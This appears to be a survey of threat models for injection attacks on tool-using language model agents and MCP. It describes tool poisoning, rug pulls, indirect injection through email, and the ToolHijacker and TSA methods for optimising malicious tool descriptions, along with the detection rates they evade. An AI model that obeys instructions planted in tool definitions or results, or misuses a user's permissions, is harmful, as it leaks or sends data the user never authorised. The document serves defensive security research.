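# Threat models for tool-invocation injection attacks on language model agents

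## How agents call tools and what a threat model must state

A language model produces text, so it needs software to turn that text into operations on other systems, such as sending an email or deleting a file. An agent is a language model working in a loop with such software. The model proposes calls to tools, which are functions such as "search the mailbox", and the software carries them out. The host is the application that runs the model, holds the user's permissions and sends out the calls. A tool server is a program, often from a third party, that offers tools to a host and executes calls to them.

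Many hosts and tool servers communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. About a year later, one public marketplace had more than 18,000 servers, according to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). A user can add a stranger's tool to an assistant in a minute or two, and the assistant may already have access to the user's mail, files and accounts.

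In a tool-invocation injection attack, the attacker supplies content, usually text, that causes an agent to make a tool call, or to use arguments, that the user did not authorise. The call then runs with the user's permissions. To judge a defence, a reader needs its threat model, a statement of what the attacker can and cannot do and which components the defender trusts. A defence that stops an attacker who can only email the user may fail against an attacker who wrote one of the tools.

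### The agent loop

For example, an email assistant might have three mail tools from its host, `search_mail`, `read_mail` and `send_mail`, and a currency tool, `convert_currency`, that the user added from a third-party server. The user types, "Find the latest invoice from the Danish supplier and tell me what it comes to in pounds." The loop then runs as follows.

1. The host asks each tool server what it offers. In MCP this is a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with tool definitions. A tool definition holds the tool's name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which is a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts.
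2. The host places the definitions, its own standing instructions and the user's request in the model's context, the text that the model takes as input.
3. The model proposes a call. Its output names a tool and gives arguments, for instance `search_mail` with the supplier's name.
4. The host decides whether to run the call. If it does, it sends the tool server a `tools/call` request with the same name and arguments.
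5. The server executes the call and returns a tool result. The host adds the result to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text.

In the example, the loop makes three tool calls. `search_mail` returns a list of messages, `read_mail` returns the text of an invoice for 4,200 kroner, and `convert_currency` returns a sum in pounds. The model then writes an answer without proposing another call, which ends the loop.

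Model Context Protocol's *Tools* specification page (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model picks them from context, but recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call. Older papers describe an opening handshake between host and server. The protocol dropped this handshake in July 2026, and each request now carries its own version and client details (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

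The model never connects to a data source directly, and nothing happens outside it until the host acts. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, therefore treat the host as the security boundary. There is no comparable boundary inside the model, because the currency tool's description, the supplier's invoice and the user's request all arrive as one stretch of text, and current models cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from anyone else's. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, use the term "prompt–data isomorphism" to describe how content that the host fetched as data can work as an instruction once it is in the context.

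### Five places where an attacker can act

The tool definition gives an attacker the earliest opportunity to inject instructions, because the model receives it before the user has asked for anything. Suppose the description of `convert_currency` ends by telling the model to forward the most recent message to a "rate compliance" address before any conversion. Hiding instructions to the model in a tool definition is called tool poisoning, and it can work even if the poisoned tool never runs. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026) contains 50 test cases of this kind and defines them as cases where the description steers the model into calling a different, legitimate tool with the attacker's arguments. In the email assistant, the model would forward the message using `send_mail`, and inspecting the code of `convert_currency` would not reveal the attack. A less noticeable variant leaves the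 sequence of calls unchanged. The description asks the model to add an extra recipient to every outgoing message, so the user still sees the requested email go out.

An attacker can also offer a malicious tool under the name or apparent publisher of a legitimate one, which is called tool impersonation. Or a tool's definition can be harmless when the user approves it and become malicious later, which is known in the literature as a "rug pull".

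Many more people can write into the tool result, because it can include email from anyone who has the user's address. The attacker sends an invoice with an added paragraph, `read_mail` returns it, and the paragraph enters the context. Most papers call this indirect prompt injection. The text need not look like a command. One attack in *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of such injections, uses a forged email chain that presents sending the attacker a summary of the user's mail as an approved workflow. This attacker needs no software and no contact with any tool server, but has to wait for the assistant to open the message. The currency server could also inject text through its tool result, by returning a number followed by a paragraph.

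Each tool definition has an implementation behind it, the code that runs when a call arrives. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a tool with a benign-looking interface and hidden behaviour. MCP lets a tool server run as a local process on the user's machine, so a currency server with ordinary file access could copy the stored mailbox while returning correct rates. The model proposes nothing wrong in that case, so this is not strictly an injection, and threat models differ on whether to include such attacks.

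An attacker can also target the host's configuration, which records which servers to contact, which tools to offer and which calls to run without asking. Gaire and colleagues list tampered installers and rogue updates among the attack routes, and *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) adds direct manipulation of the host's stored list of tools. An attacker who can edit the configuration might point the currency entry at another server, or add `send_mail` to the tools that need no confirmation. Every later check can then work as designed and still allow the wrong call.

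The last opening is the gap between the call that somebody checked and the call that runs. Metere describes a server that shows a harmless schema when the host lists its tools, then changes it before the host makes a call. The gap can also arise when a user approves a call. Huang and colleagues found that the approval windows of two widely used hosts, Claude Desktop and Cline, display all the arguments but require horizontal scrolling to reveal long values, so a user can approve a call after seeing only part of what the host will send. The problem is old. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier authority check, since the authority may have changed.

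### The confused deputy

Most of these attacks involve no stolen password or broken access rule. The mail service receives a valid request from a host that the user authorised to send mail. Security engineers call this pattern the confused deputy, after Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Customers could also name a file to receive their debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the compiler's directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the right permission. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the customer's request, and no way to specify which one it was using.

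The email assistant is in the same position, because it has the user's authority to send mail and the invoice supplies the address. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a resource and grants access to it. A customer who could not open the billing file therefore could not pass it to the compiler either. This remedy is harder to apply to an agent because the confusion occurs inside the model's context, where sentences do not keep such a capability attached. Some newer designs try to attach one from outside by labeling each piece of data with its source.

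### The parts of a threat model

A usable threat model has seven parts. The table lists each part, the question it answers, and a complete answer for the email assistant, assuming the host opens a confirmation window before sending any message.

| Part | What it settles | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | What the defender wants to protect | The contents of the mailbox, and the power to send mail in the user's name |
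| Attacker's goal | Which event counts as a successful attack | The host sends a message that the user's request does not authorise |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows and can observe | Knows the host software, the names of the tools and the design of the defence; does not know the user's request; sees any message that reaches an address of their own |
| Capabilities | What the attacker can do | Sends the user any number of emails with any content, and rewrites them after a failure |
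| Limits | What the attacker cannot do | Cannot alter the model, the host, its configuration, any tool definition or any tool's code; cannot sign in to the mailbox |
| Trusted base | Which components must behave correctly for the security claim to hold | The operating system, the host and its configuration, the mail tools, the currency server, the confirmation window and the user who reads it; the model is outside |
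| Exclusions | What the claim does not cover | Tampering with the model's training, a user who asks for something harmful, denial of service, and wrong answers that lead to no tool call |

This table accompanies the claim that no email can make the host send an unauthorised message, even if the model follows the email's instructions exactly.

A threat model's limits state what the attacker is assumed unable to do, while its trusted base lists the components that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. These are separate entries because a trusted component can fail without an attack. For example, a bug that skips the confirmation window for messages with attachments would make the claim false even if nobody had tampered with the host.

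Published threat models vary in how carefully they specify these parts. *Trident* (2026), a design that splits the agent's work among several models, describes the attacker's knowledge fairly completely. Its attacker is adaptive, meaning that the attacker knows the whole design, including the language its policies are written in, and can adjust the injected text to it. Results against a weaker attacker are little evidence of how well a defence would work against this one. Trident's attacker cannot see the models' contexts but can observe effects in the outside world, such as an email that arrives.

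A threat model should state the attacker's goal just as precisely, because the goal determines what an experiment counts as a successful attack. Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that end in an unauthorised outcome, but they define that outcome differently, so two rates of 5% can describe quite different levels of safety. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) counts a failure whenever a call with side effects differs from what the user's request authorises, and the program that judges this never consults the defence under test. *LivePI* tests whether the attacker's particular aim was achieved. If the assistant sends a message to the wrong person, but not the message the attacker wanted, the first test counts a failure of the defence, while a test of the attacker's aim may count nothing.

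### Moving one component

In the table, the currency server is part of the trusted base. The attacker can only get in through text inside an email, so a defence that stops attacks through email text covers every attack in this threat model.

Suppose the currency server is no longer trusted and everything else stays the same. Its definition and results may both carry instructions, and its schema may change between listing and call. If it runs locally, its code may read the mailbox without proposing a tool call, and the confirmation window never opens because no message goes through `send_mail`. An attacker can now use four of the five openings through this server, whereas before the only opening was the result of reading mail. A defence that treats emails as suspect but passes tool definitions to the model unchanged was complete under the old threat model but is badly incomplete under the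 new one.

Designs differ on whether they trust the tools. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* includes tool implementations in its trusted base. *ToolGuardian* assumes that the tool itself may be the adversary, and trusts the operating system, the model's weights and its own enforcement components. A currency tool that secretly sends its inputs to a third party is therefore out of scope for the first paper but the central case for the second. Their success rates are not comparable because they measure defense against different threats.

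A component in the trusted base may still be unreliable. In *RFC 9334*, an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force on remote checks of a machine's state, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues distinguish trust, a choice one makes about another system, from trustworthiness, a quality of that system. A threat model records which components were chosen as trusted, and its reader still has to ask whether they are trustworthy. The user's attention in the confirmation window is a weak entry in the table above. Huang and colleagues assume instead that people who see many approval requests come to accept them without careful reading.

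Recent designs agree more about the model than about any other component. *Trident* and Metere both leave it out of the trusted base. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, go further and assume that the model obeys every injected instruction whose target tool it can see. This is pessimistic about current models, but it means the result does not depend on how well a particular model resists injection, so it still holds when a new model is released. A threat model that included the language model in the trusted base would assume away most text-based attacks.

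### Reference monitors and least privilege

If the model may obey the attacker, something outside it has to control which of its proposed calls run. A gate is a check outside the model that decides which tools the model may see or which proposed calls may run. The standard for such a check is the reference monitor, an idea from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). The study was written for the United States Air Force, which wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer and had to assume that one of them was hostile. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a copy of the current US government wording, requires a reference monitor to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test with assurance that the analysis and tests are complete. A language model fails the last condition, which is a good reason to keep it out of the gate. A gate in the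 host can meet all three conditions for calls that pass through the host, but it is not always invoked when a local tool server opens files directly. One answer is to move the check to a lower layer of the system. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) puts its monitor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which reduces the trusted base to the kernel and the monitor's own programs.

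A gate also needs a rule to enforce, and the oldest candidate is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder say that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges needed to complete the job, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. The question about the Danish invoice requires only reading mail and converting a sum, so a host that withheld `send_mail` for that request would leave a poisoned invoice with nothing to exploit. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) identifies the fundamental problem as agents having more authority than their tasks need, but acknowledges that this authority is difficult to reduce without breaking functions people want. For example, if the user's next request is "Reply and confirm the amount", the agent needs `send_mail` while the invoice is still in the context. The host could restrict the recipient to the supplier,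 which helps unless the supplier is the attacker.

### What hashes and signatures prove

Gates and allowlists act on names, descriptions and files, so a host needs to verify that these are the ones it approved. Two cryptographic tools provide most of this verification.

A hash function H turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that give the same one. If the host stores H(d) when the user approves the currency tool's definition d, and later receives a definition d′, then H(d′) = H(d) shows that d′ is identical to d. It doesn't show whether d was deceptive to begin with or who wrote it. The host must also keep the stored hash where the attacker cannot replace it.

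A digital signature also links data to the key that signed it. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer computes the signature from the private key and the data, and anyone with the public key can check whether the signature came from that private key and exactly that data. A valid signature on the currency tool's definition therefore proves that the holder of a certain key signed those bytes at some time. It does not prove that the key belongs to the company the user has in mind. Hosts usually establish that with a trust root, a protected list of keys that the operator has decided to accept.

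A valid signature does not prove good intentions, because a developer can poison a description and then sign it. It also does not prove that the code on the server matches the description, or that the definition is current, since an attacker can resend an old signed version. Metere makes a similar point about TLS certificates, the signed documents that let a browser or a host confirm which internet address it has reached. An attacker who owns a domain can get a valid certificate for it, so the certificate shows that the host has reached that domain, but not whether the host should take tools from it.

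### Three things called attestation

An attestation is, loosely, a signed statement that one party uses to decide whether to trust another. Papers on agent security use the word for three different statements, and a reader who confuses them will think a design offers protection that it doesn't.

In Metere's work, an attestation is a small document that a server publishes to tie its identity to a sensitivity level, such as "internal" or "restricted". The document is signed with a key in the host's trust root. For the currency server, a trusted party would be vouching that the server may handle data up to a certain level. The host uses the attestation to decide whether to deal with the server at all. Metere notes that it does not stop an admitted server from misbehaving within the tools the host has granted it.

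Iyer and Babu use the word for a reference description of a tool, signed by a trusted party. For `convert_currency`, it records what the tool needs, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires. If the server later presents a description with different values, a verifier detects the difference and restores the signed ones. This protects the gate against forged descriptions. It cannot detect code that does something other than what its description says, so Iyer and Babu add a separate runtime check.

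Both of these are signed attestations, in which a party the host trusts makes a statement about a server or a tool. In remote attestation, the subject of *RFC 9334*, the evidence comes from a machine instead. Protected hardware or firmware computes a hash of the program it has loaded and signs it, and a remote verifier compares that hash with the one it expects. For the currency server, this would be evidence that a particular program, byte for byte, was running. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) apply remote attestation to the software that filters an agent's behaviour. They warn against presenting it as proof of safety, since a program can be exactly the expected one and still make mistakes. The email assistant's threat model trusts whoever runs the host, but Jin and colleagues treat that party as the suspected attacker,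 an agent's developer who advertises a safety filter and then secretly leaves it out.

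## ToolHijacker: an attacker who can only publish a tool

The attacker in this section can only publish a tool on an open platform and hope that agents choose it. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) specify this attacker in detail in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* and call their attack ToolHijacker. It is a kind of tool poisoning, since the harmful text sits in a tool definition. The text makes the model pick the attacker's tool over legitimate tools that do the same job, rather than misuse some other tool.

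The attacker chooses a target task, such as currency conversion, without knowing how users will word their requests. They cannot read the other definitions in the host's tool library or learn how many of them the host shows the model for a given request. They also cannot query the model or the search component that picks those definitions, or see the parameters of either. They have only the platform's public template for writing a definition and their own computer, with whatever models they can run on it. Shi and colleagues call this the "no-box" setting. It is a little stricter than real life, because someone who runs a remote tool sees calls arriving and could revise a definition that attracts none.

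Every other component, including the host, the model and the other tools, is uncompromised and works as designed. The attack does not depend on a software bug that a patch could remove.

### Retrieval, then selection

A host with thousands of tools cannot fit every definition into the model's context, so a common design narrows the list first. Suppose the library contains the definitions D = {d₁, …, dₙ} and the user sends a request q. A retriever turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. One encoder, f_q, handles requests and another, f_d, handles definitions. The retriever scores each definition dⱼ by the similarity Sim(f_q(q), f_d(dⱼ)) and keeps the k highest-scoring definitions, a set denoted Top-k(q; D).

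In the second step the model E reads the request and the k surviving definitions and names one tool:

E(q, Top-k(q; D)) = d*

The attacker adds one definition, dₜ, to the library. To succeed, dₜ has to get into the top k and the model then has to choose it. The attacker would like to maximise how often both happen, but cannot calculate this without q, D, k, the retriever and the model. So they build a substitute for each, which Shi and colleagues call a "shadow" and mark with a prime. With m′ substitute requests, the attacker looks for the definition that maximises

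(1/m′) · Σᵢ 1[ E′(q′ᵢ, Top-k′(q′ᵢ; D′ ∪ {dₜ})) = dₜ ]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the substitute model picks the malicious tool for request i and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the share of substitute requests for which the model picks the malicious tool.

In this example, a library holds two benign tools, `convert_currency` and `read_invoice`, and the attacker's tool, `fx_quote`. The retriever keeps two of the three for each request. The attacker has written four substitute requests and tests a first draft of the `fx_quote` definition on them. The similarity scores below are invented.

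| Substitute request | `convert_currency` | `read_invoice` | `fx_quote` | Retrieved | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert 4,200 kroner to pounds | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.86 | `fx_quote`, `convert_currency` | `fx_quote` |
| What does this invoice come to in pounds? | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.58 | `read_invoice`, `convert_currency` | `convert_currency` |
| How many euros is 90 dollars? | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.77 | `convert_currency`, `fx_quote` | `convert_currency` |
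| Today's rate for the yen | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.75 | `fx_quote`, `convert_currency` | `fx_quote` |

The draft scores 2/4, or 0.5. For the invoice request, the retriever didn't return the tool, so the model never saw it. For the euro request, the model saw both converters and chose the legitimate one. Shi and colleagues write one part of the description for retrieval and another for selection. When they removed the selection part, the retriever still returned the malicious tool every time, but the model chose it in only 5% of trials. When they removed the retrieval part, the tool reached the top five in 65% of trials and the model chose it in 63%.

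A score on substitutes is only useful if it carries over to requests, retrievers and models that the attacker has never seen. One reason to expect that it will is that retrievers are designed to place paraphrases close together, so any decent one should place "DKK 4,200 in sterling?" near the first row of the table, even though that request is not in it. Shi and colleagues add that different retrievers learn overlapping patterns of meaning, and that language models respond similarly because they share much of their training data and training methods. Their tests on one task support this for the version of the attack in which a language model proposes rewrites and the attacker keeps the best. Eight different substitute models gave average success rates between 94.75% and 99.5%, and a single substitute request was enough for 92%. A second version, which uses a substitute model's internal gradients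 to alter individual tokens, carried over less reliably, and its success rate fell to 34% in the worst pairing. *ToolFlood* (2026) identifies this reliance on transfer as a weakness of such attacks. It describes an attack that crowds the valid tools out of the top k without targeting the model. The attacker has to publish several tools if k is more than one.

### Results on the 2025 models

Shi and colleagues tested eight models, from Llama-2-7B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with four retrievers and two public collections of tools. The collections were MetaTool, which has 199 benign tools, and ToolBench, which has 9,650 after cleaning. For each target task, the attacker had five substitute requests, and the researchers tested the malicious definition on 100 other requests.

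In the April 2025 version of the study, which used seven target tasks per collection, GPT-4o chose the malicious tool in 675 of 700 MetaTool trials (96.43%). The February 2026 version, for the NDSS security conference, used ten tasks and reported 96.7% on MetaTool and 88.2% on ToolBench. Without an attack, GPT-4o picked a correct tool for 99.6% of MetaTool requests. Retrieval was hardly an obstacle even in ToolBench, where one malicious definition among 9,650 benign ones reached the top five results 96.1% of the time. Cruder attacks did much worse. A description that simply orders the model to choose the tool succeeded in 6% of MetaTool trials, largely because the retriever seldom returned it.

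Two features of the set-up favour the attacker. The attacker is not supposed to know k, the number of tools retrieved, yet in the main experiments the substitute system and the real one both retrieved five. When the attacker tuned the definition on only two tools, success fell by 16 percentage points as the real k rose from one to five, and by 50 points for the gradient version. The selection prompt also told the model to choose exactly one tool and gave it no option to reject them all.

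The defences did little to stop the attack. StruQ trains a model to follow instructions only from a trusted part of its input and to treat the rest as data. Against the model trained by StruQ's developers, the attack succeeded in 99.71% of MetaTool trials. SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer safe answers to injected ones, reduced this to 96.71%. Shi and colleagues explain that their tool descriptions contain no obviously foreign instruction. A more basic difficulty is that a model must let tool descriptions influence its choice between tools, so training it to ignore commands in them does not teach it which promotional claims to discount.

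They also tried to detect the malicious definitions. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and windowed perplexity applies the measure to short stretches, so that an odd passage is not averaged out by the fluent text around it. On MetaTool, windowed perplexity missed six of the seven definitions that a language model had written (85.71%) and four of the seven gradient-based ones, which read less naturally. It raised no false alarms on the 199 legitimate definitions.

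### What has changed since

In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) repeated ToolHijacker in October 2026 on newer models than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the same no-access attacker, and compared it with their own attack, TSA. TSA also repeatedly rewrites a tool definition against a substitute model, but it rewards natural wording as well as selection. The table gives the share of trials in which each model chose the malicious tool from ten. Dai and colleagues assembled the TSABench collection from real MCP platforms.

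| Attack | GPT-5, MetaTool | GPT-5, TSABench | Qwen3.8-27B, MetaTool | Qwen3.8-27B, TSABench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolHijacker | 88.65% | 80.85% | 62.41% | 71.63% |
| TSA | 90.07% | 92.13% | 75.18% | 75.18% |

The 96% and 89% figures come from different experiments, so the drop doesn't show that model makers have made progress. Dai and colleagues gave the agent ten or twenty tools directly instead of retrieving five, and they used different tasks. In their experiment, ToolHijacker succeeded more often against GPT-5 than against Llama-3.3-70B, even though they had tuned the definitions on Llama. GPT-5 was more than a year old by then, so we can infer little from these results about the strongest models of late 2026.

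Results for some other recent models vary widely. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied web pages that offer tools to a visiting agent. Its attacker controls a script on the page, which gives much more access than publishing a tool. When the malicious description presented the tool as a required step, the attack succeeded in 78% of runs with GPT-5.4, 62% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 38% with Claude Opus 4.6. When the description buried the instruction in more than a thousand words of compliance jargon, Gemini's rate rose to 72% and Claude's dropped to zero in 40 runs. Success therefore depends on both the model and the wording, which an attacker can change. In another test, the script claimed the legitimate tool's name before that tool could register. All three models then called the malicious tool every time because it was the only version available.

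In tests by Dai and colleagues, three scanners built for MCP missed almost all of ToolHijacker's definitions. A language model instructed to look for malicious descriptions flagged 85.3% of them, but none from TSA, the successor to ToolHijacker. People also found ToolHijacker's descriptions more suspicious. When they ranked six descriptions from most suspicious (1) to least (6), ToolHijacker's averaged 2.68, TSA's 4.00 and the honest one 4.03. A filter for pushy language would therefore catch the 2025 ToolHijacker attack but miss TSA, which took about four and a half minutes of computing per task.

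### What a chosen tool can do

ToolHijacker counts an attack as successful once the agent selects the attacker's tool. Shi and colleagues assume that the attacker controls what happens next, because an agent runs the tool it has picked without further checks. *SEAL* (2026) tested this assumption with a tool that deletes a local file and another that returns a fake security alert to make the agent abandon its task. On a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B, the rate of harm closely tracked the rate of selection, as expected if the agent runs selected tools unchecked.

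The data a tool can access depends on where the tool runs. A remote `fx_quote` receives only the arguments that the agent passes, perhaps an amount and two currency codes. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents tool definitions that get the tool chosen and also induce the agent to put the user's prompt, the conversation or the list of installed tools into those arguments. Its attacker is stronger than ToolHijacker's because it can experiment on a private copy of the victim's agent. When the target was the user's prompt, the agent chose the attacker's tool for 92% of test users and then copied the prompt into the arguments almost word for word. With an adapted version of ToolHijacker, the agent chose the tool for 85% of test users but copied the prompt less accurately.

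A tool that runs on the user's machine can usually read the files that the agent can read, including saved passwords and the agent's stored memory, without asking for them. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines this case. Its attacker is much like ToolHijacker's, who knows the public protocols, uploads a tool to an open platform, and has no access to the user's agent or tasks. MalTool's attacker also has a language model that writes code. The attack works only if a user installs the tool, the agent selects it, and its code does something harmful. ToolHijacker addresses the second condition and MalTool the third.

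Hu and colleagues list 13 harmful behaviours. Some leak data, such as by sending files to the attacker or using stolen credentials. Others corrupt data, such as by planting false records in the agent's memory, and the rest tie up the machine or encrypt its files. The researchers had coding models write tools for each behaviour and ran every candidate in a closed test environment. They kept the 1,300 standalone malicious tools that did the harm and differed enough in structure from earlier ones. They also inserted such code into 5,727 real tools to make Trojans, which still work as advertised. All 130 Trojans in a sample performed both their advertised function and their hidden one. A gate that checks only the calls would let Trojans through, just as it would let through the currency server described earlier, which copies the mailbox while returning correct rates.

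Despite their safety training, the coding models GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro all produced working tools for every behaviour, at an average cost of 1.6 to 3.3 cents per tool. An attacker can therefore afford to publish hundreds of variants.

Scanners had a bad trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. VirusTotal, which pools many commercial antivirus engines, missed all 1,300 standalone tools. Cisco's MCP Scanner rarely raised a false alarm, but it missed every example of six of the 13 behaviours. Hu and colleagues also combined six detectors and counted a tool as malicious if any of them flagged it. The combination still missed 332 of the 1,300 tools, including 85 of the 100 that hijack a graphics processor, and it flagged about two thirds of 1,147 legitimate code repositories.

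A malicious local tool can do harm without a description that gets the agent to select it. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) points out that a locally installed server can run its code during installation and again at each start, with the user's full permissions and, in several popular hosts, no sandbox by default. ToolHijacker therefore matters most for remote tools and sandboxed local ones.

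### Whether the tool gets into the library

All the ToolHijacker experiments place the malicious definition in the library by hand. In practice, a platform must first accept the tool, and then either a user must install it or a host must take tools directly from the platform.

Getting a tool listed on MCP platforms has been easy. For *Beyond the Protocol*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) submitted a harmless test server to three large platforms, Smithery.ai, MCP.so and Glama. The server's code imitated an attack and its documentation said so, but all three platforms listed it, and Glama labelled it safe to use. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found that 6.75% of the entries on MCP.so had invalid links to their server files, so the platform evidently did not even check that the software existed. The official MCP registry asks publishers to prove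 ownership of an address or code repository but does not review the code.

Installation is less certain, and there is less evidence for it. Song and colleagues asked 20 people to build a travel-planning agent from a mock platform with 13 servers, four of them malicious. Fifteen people (75%) chose at least one malicious server. Participants picked about three servers each, and someone choosing three at random would pick a malicious one about 71% of the time. The result therefore suggests that the participants' judgement gave them no protection, but it does not show that the malicious servers were especially attractive. Even after a warning, only one person found all four. A real platform also has thousands of honest tools, and a new tool with no reputation may go unnoticed among them.

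Attackers have found ways around that problem. The best-documented cases involve skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when it needs them. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes an early 2026 campaign on the ClawHub marketplace. Investigators traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts. The attackers used names close to those of popular skills and inflated the download counts and ratings. To publish, they needed one file and an account more than a week old.

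The share of malicious entries varies with where and when it is measured. An audit of ClawHub during that campaign found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, about 12%, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026). Broader counts give far lower rates. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a survey of 98,380 skills in which researchers confirmed 157 as malicious from their behaviour, and *MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 among 150,108 after manual review. Both counts are lower bounds, since neither includes attacks the initial search missed. Still, most of what an agent could install is benign, and malicious entries appear in bursts.

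Detected attacks also look different from ToolHijacker. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86.3% of them contained instructions for the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite first. This is an ordinary malware trick that needs no carefully tuned description. The sample comes mostly from a few large campaigns, so it may reflect those attackers' habits more than what works. Optimised descriptions are also harder to spot, so they would be under-represented in any collection of detected attacks.

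By November 2026, some marketplaces had responded by scanning skills automatically, and they could flag suspicious ones or restrict their visibility, according to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026). This makes attacks harder, but *MalSkills* had already found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that advertised security checks. Stricter scanning risks the kind of false alarms that Hu and colleagues measured. If their combined detector performed as it did on tool repositories, scanning those 150,108 skills would flag roughly 98,000 benign ones and catch some of the 400 malicious ones.

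## The Model Context Protocol and its registry: what deployed systems check

Once a user has added a tool server, the Model Context Protocol does little to stop that server's text from reaching the model. Under the specification of 28 July 2026, the latest as of 23 November, the server writes the whole tool definition. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) point out in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* that the description has no length limit and no restrictions on content.

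Tool names only have to be unique within one server, so two servers can both offer `send_mail`. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that hosts tell such tools apart, for instance by adding a server identifier to each name. It warns against using a server's self-reported name as this identifier, because another server may have the same name.

A server may also change its list of tools. If it supports change notifications, it should notify the hosts that subscribe to them. Each list also includes a `ttlMs` value, which specifies how long the host should treat the list as fresh (five minutes in the specification's example). Neither feature protects against a change after approval, because the server controls both. When the host fetches the new list, the tools specification does not require it to compare the definitions with the ones the user approved, or to ask the user again.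 Shaikh and Montaruli reported this gap to the maintainers of MCP's software development kit, who rejected the report and replied that the host's review of tool calls provides the protection. Under ETDI, a proposal to sign definitions, the host would ask the user again after a change.

The 2026 revision forbids a server from varying its tool list between connections or in response to earlier requests, but the list may still depend on the credentials that the host presents. A server could therefore offer a poisoned tool to customers and hide it from an auditor's account. A malicious server could also break the rule.

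The specification's security section places requirements only on servers, which must validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise their outputs. It only recommends that hosts ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the user the arguments before sending them, check results before passing them to the model, and keep logs. A malicious server will ignore the requirements, and a host can skip every recommendation and still conform to the protocol.

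SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* (2026) says the revision shifts critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators. For example, the revision removes sessions, which linked a host's successive requests. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, now returns an identifier, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. The Model Context Protocol specification advises servers to check on every call that the caller is allowed to use that identifier. If a server has no authentication, anyone who obtains the identifier can use it, and an attacker could try to get it from the model through an injected instruction.

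### What TLS and OAuth establish

TLS encrypts the connection to a remote tool server and confirms which domain the host has reached. A local server that exchanges messages with the host through standard input and output does not use TLS.

OAuth lets a user give a host limited access to an account without handing over the password. The user approves access in a browser, an authorization server sends the host a short-lived code, and the host exchanges the code for a token that it includes in later requests. In a mix-up attack, the host receives a code from an honest authorization server but attributes it to the attacker's server and sends it there. In its May post on the release candidate, Model Context Protocol (2026) notes that this kind of attack is more prevalent in MCP because one client deals with many servers.

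To fix this, the revision says the authorization server should include its name in its response, though it does not have to yet. Before redeeming the code, the host must compare that name with the one it recorded, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*. This check only works with servers that include their name. Hosts must also store credentials separately for each authorization server and never reuse them with another.

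These rules help keep tokens from unauthorized parties, but in a confused deputy attack the host already holds a valid token and uses it on the attacker's behalf. OAuth also doesn't show whether a server's definitions are accurate, whether they have changed, or what the server does with the data it receives. Many servers don't use it at all. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a survey of 7,973 remote MCP servers in which 40.55% had no authentication. MCP authorization also still relies on a person approving access in a browser, which is a problem for agents that run unattended. The Model Context Protocol roadmap of August 2026 lists a standard way to recognise agents' own identities as future work.

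### Security requirements as formal predicates

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MCPSECBENCH*, write down what a secure MCP deployment would require as formal predicates, which are statements that are either true or false of a given run. Anything that makes a required statement false counts as an attack. Their requirement for tool servers is

∀p, t, r: Execute(t) ∧ Yields(t, r) ⇒ Verified(t) ∧ ¬Violates(p, t, r)

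In words, if a server runs tool t and gets response r, then t must be verified, and r must not break the safety rules that apply to the user's prompt p. "Verified" means that t is a trusted function with a valid signature. A change after approval adds a malicious modification δ to the tool:

t′ = t + δ ⇒ ¬Verified(t′)

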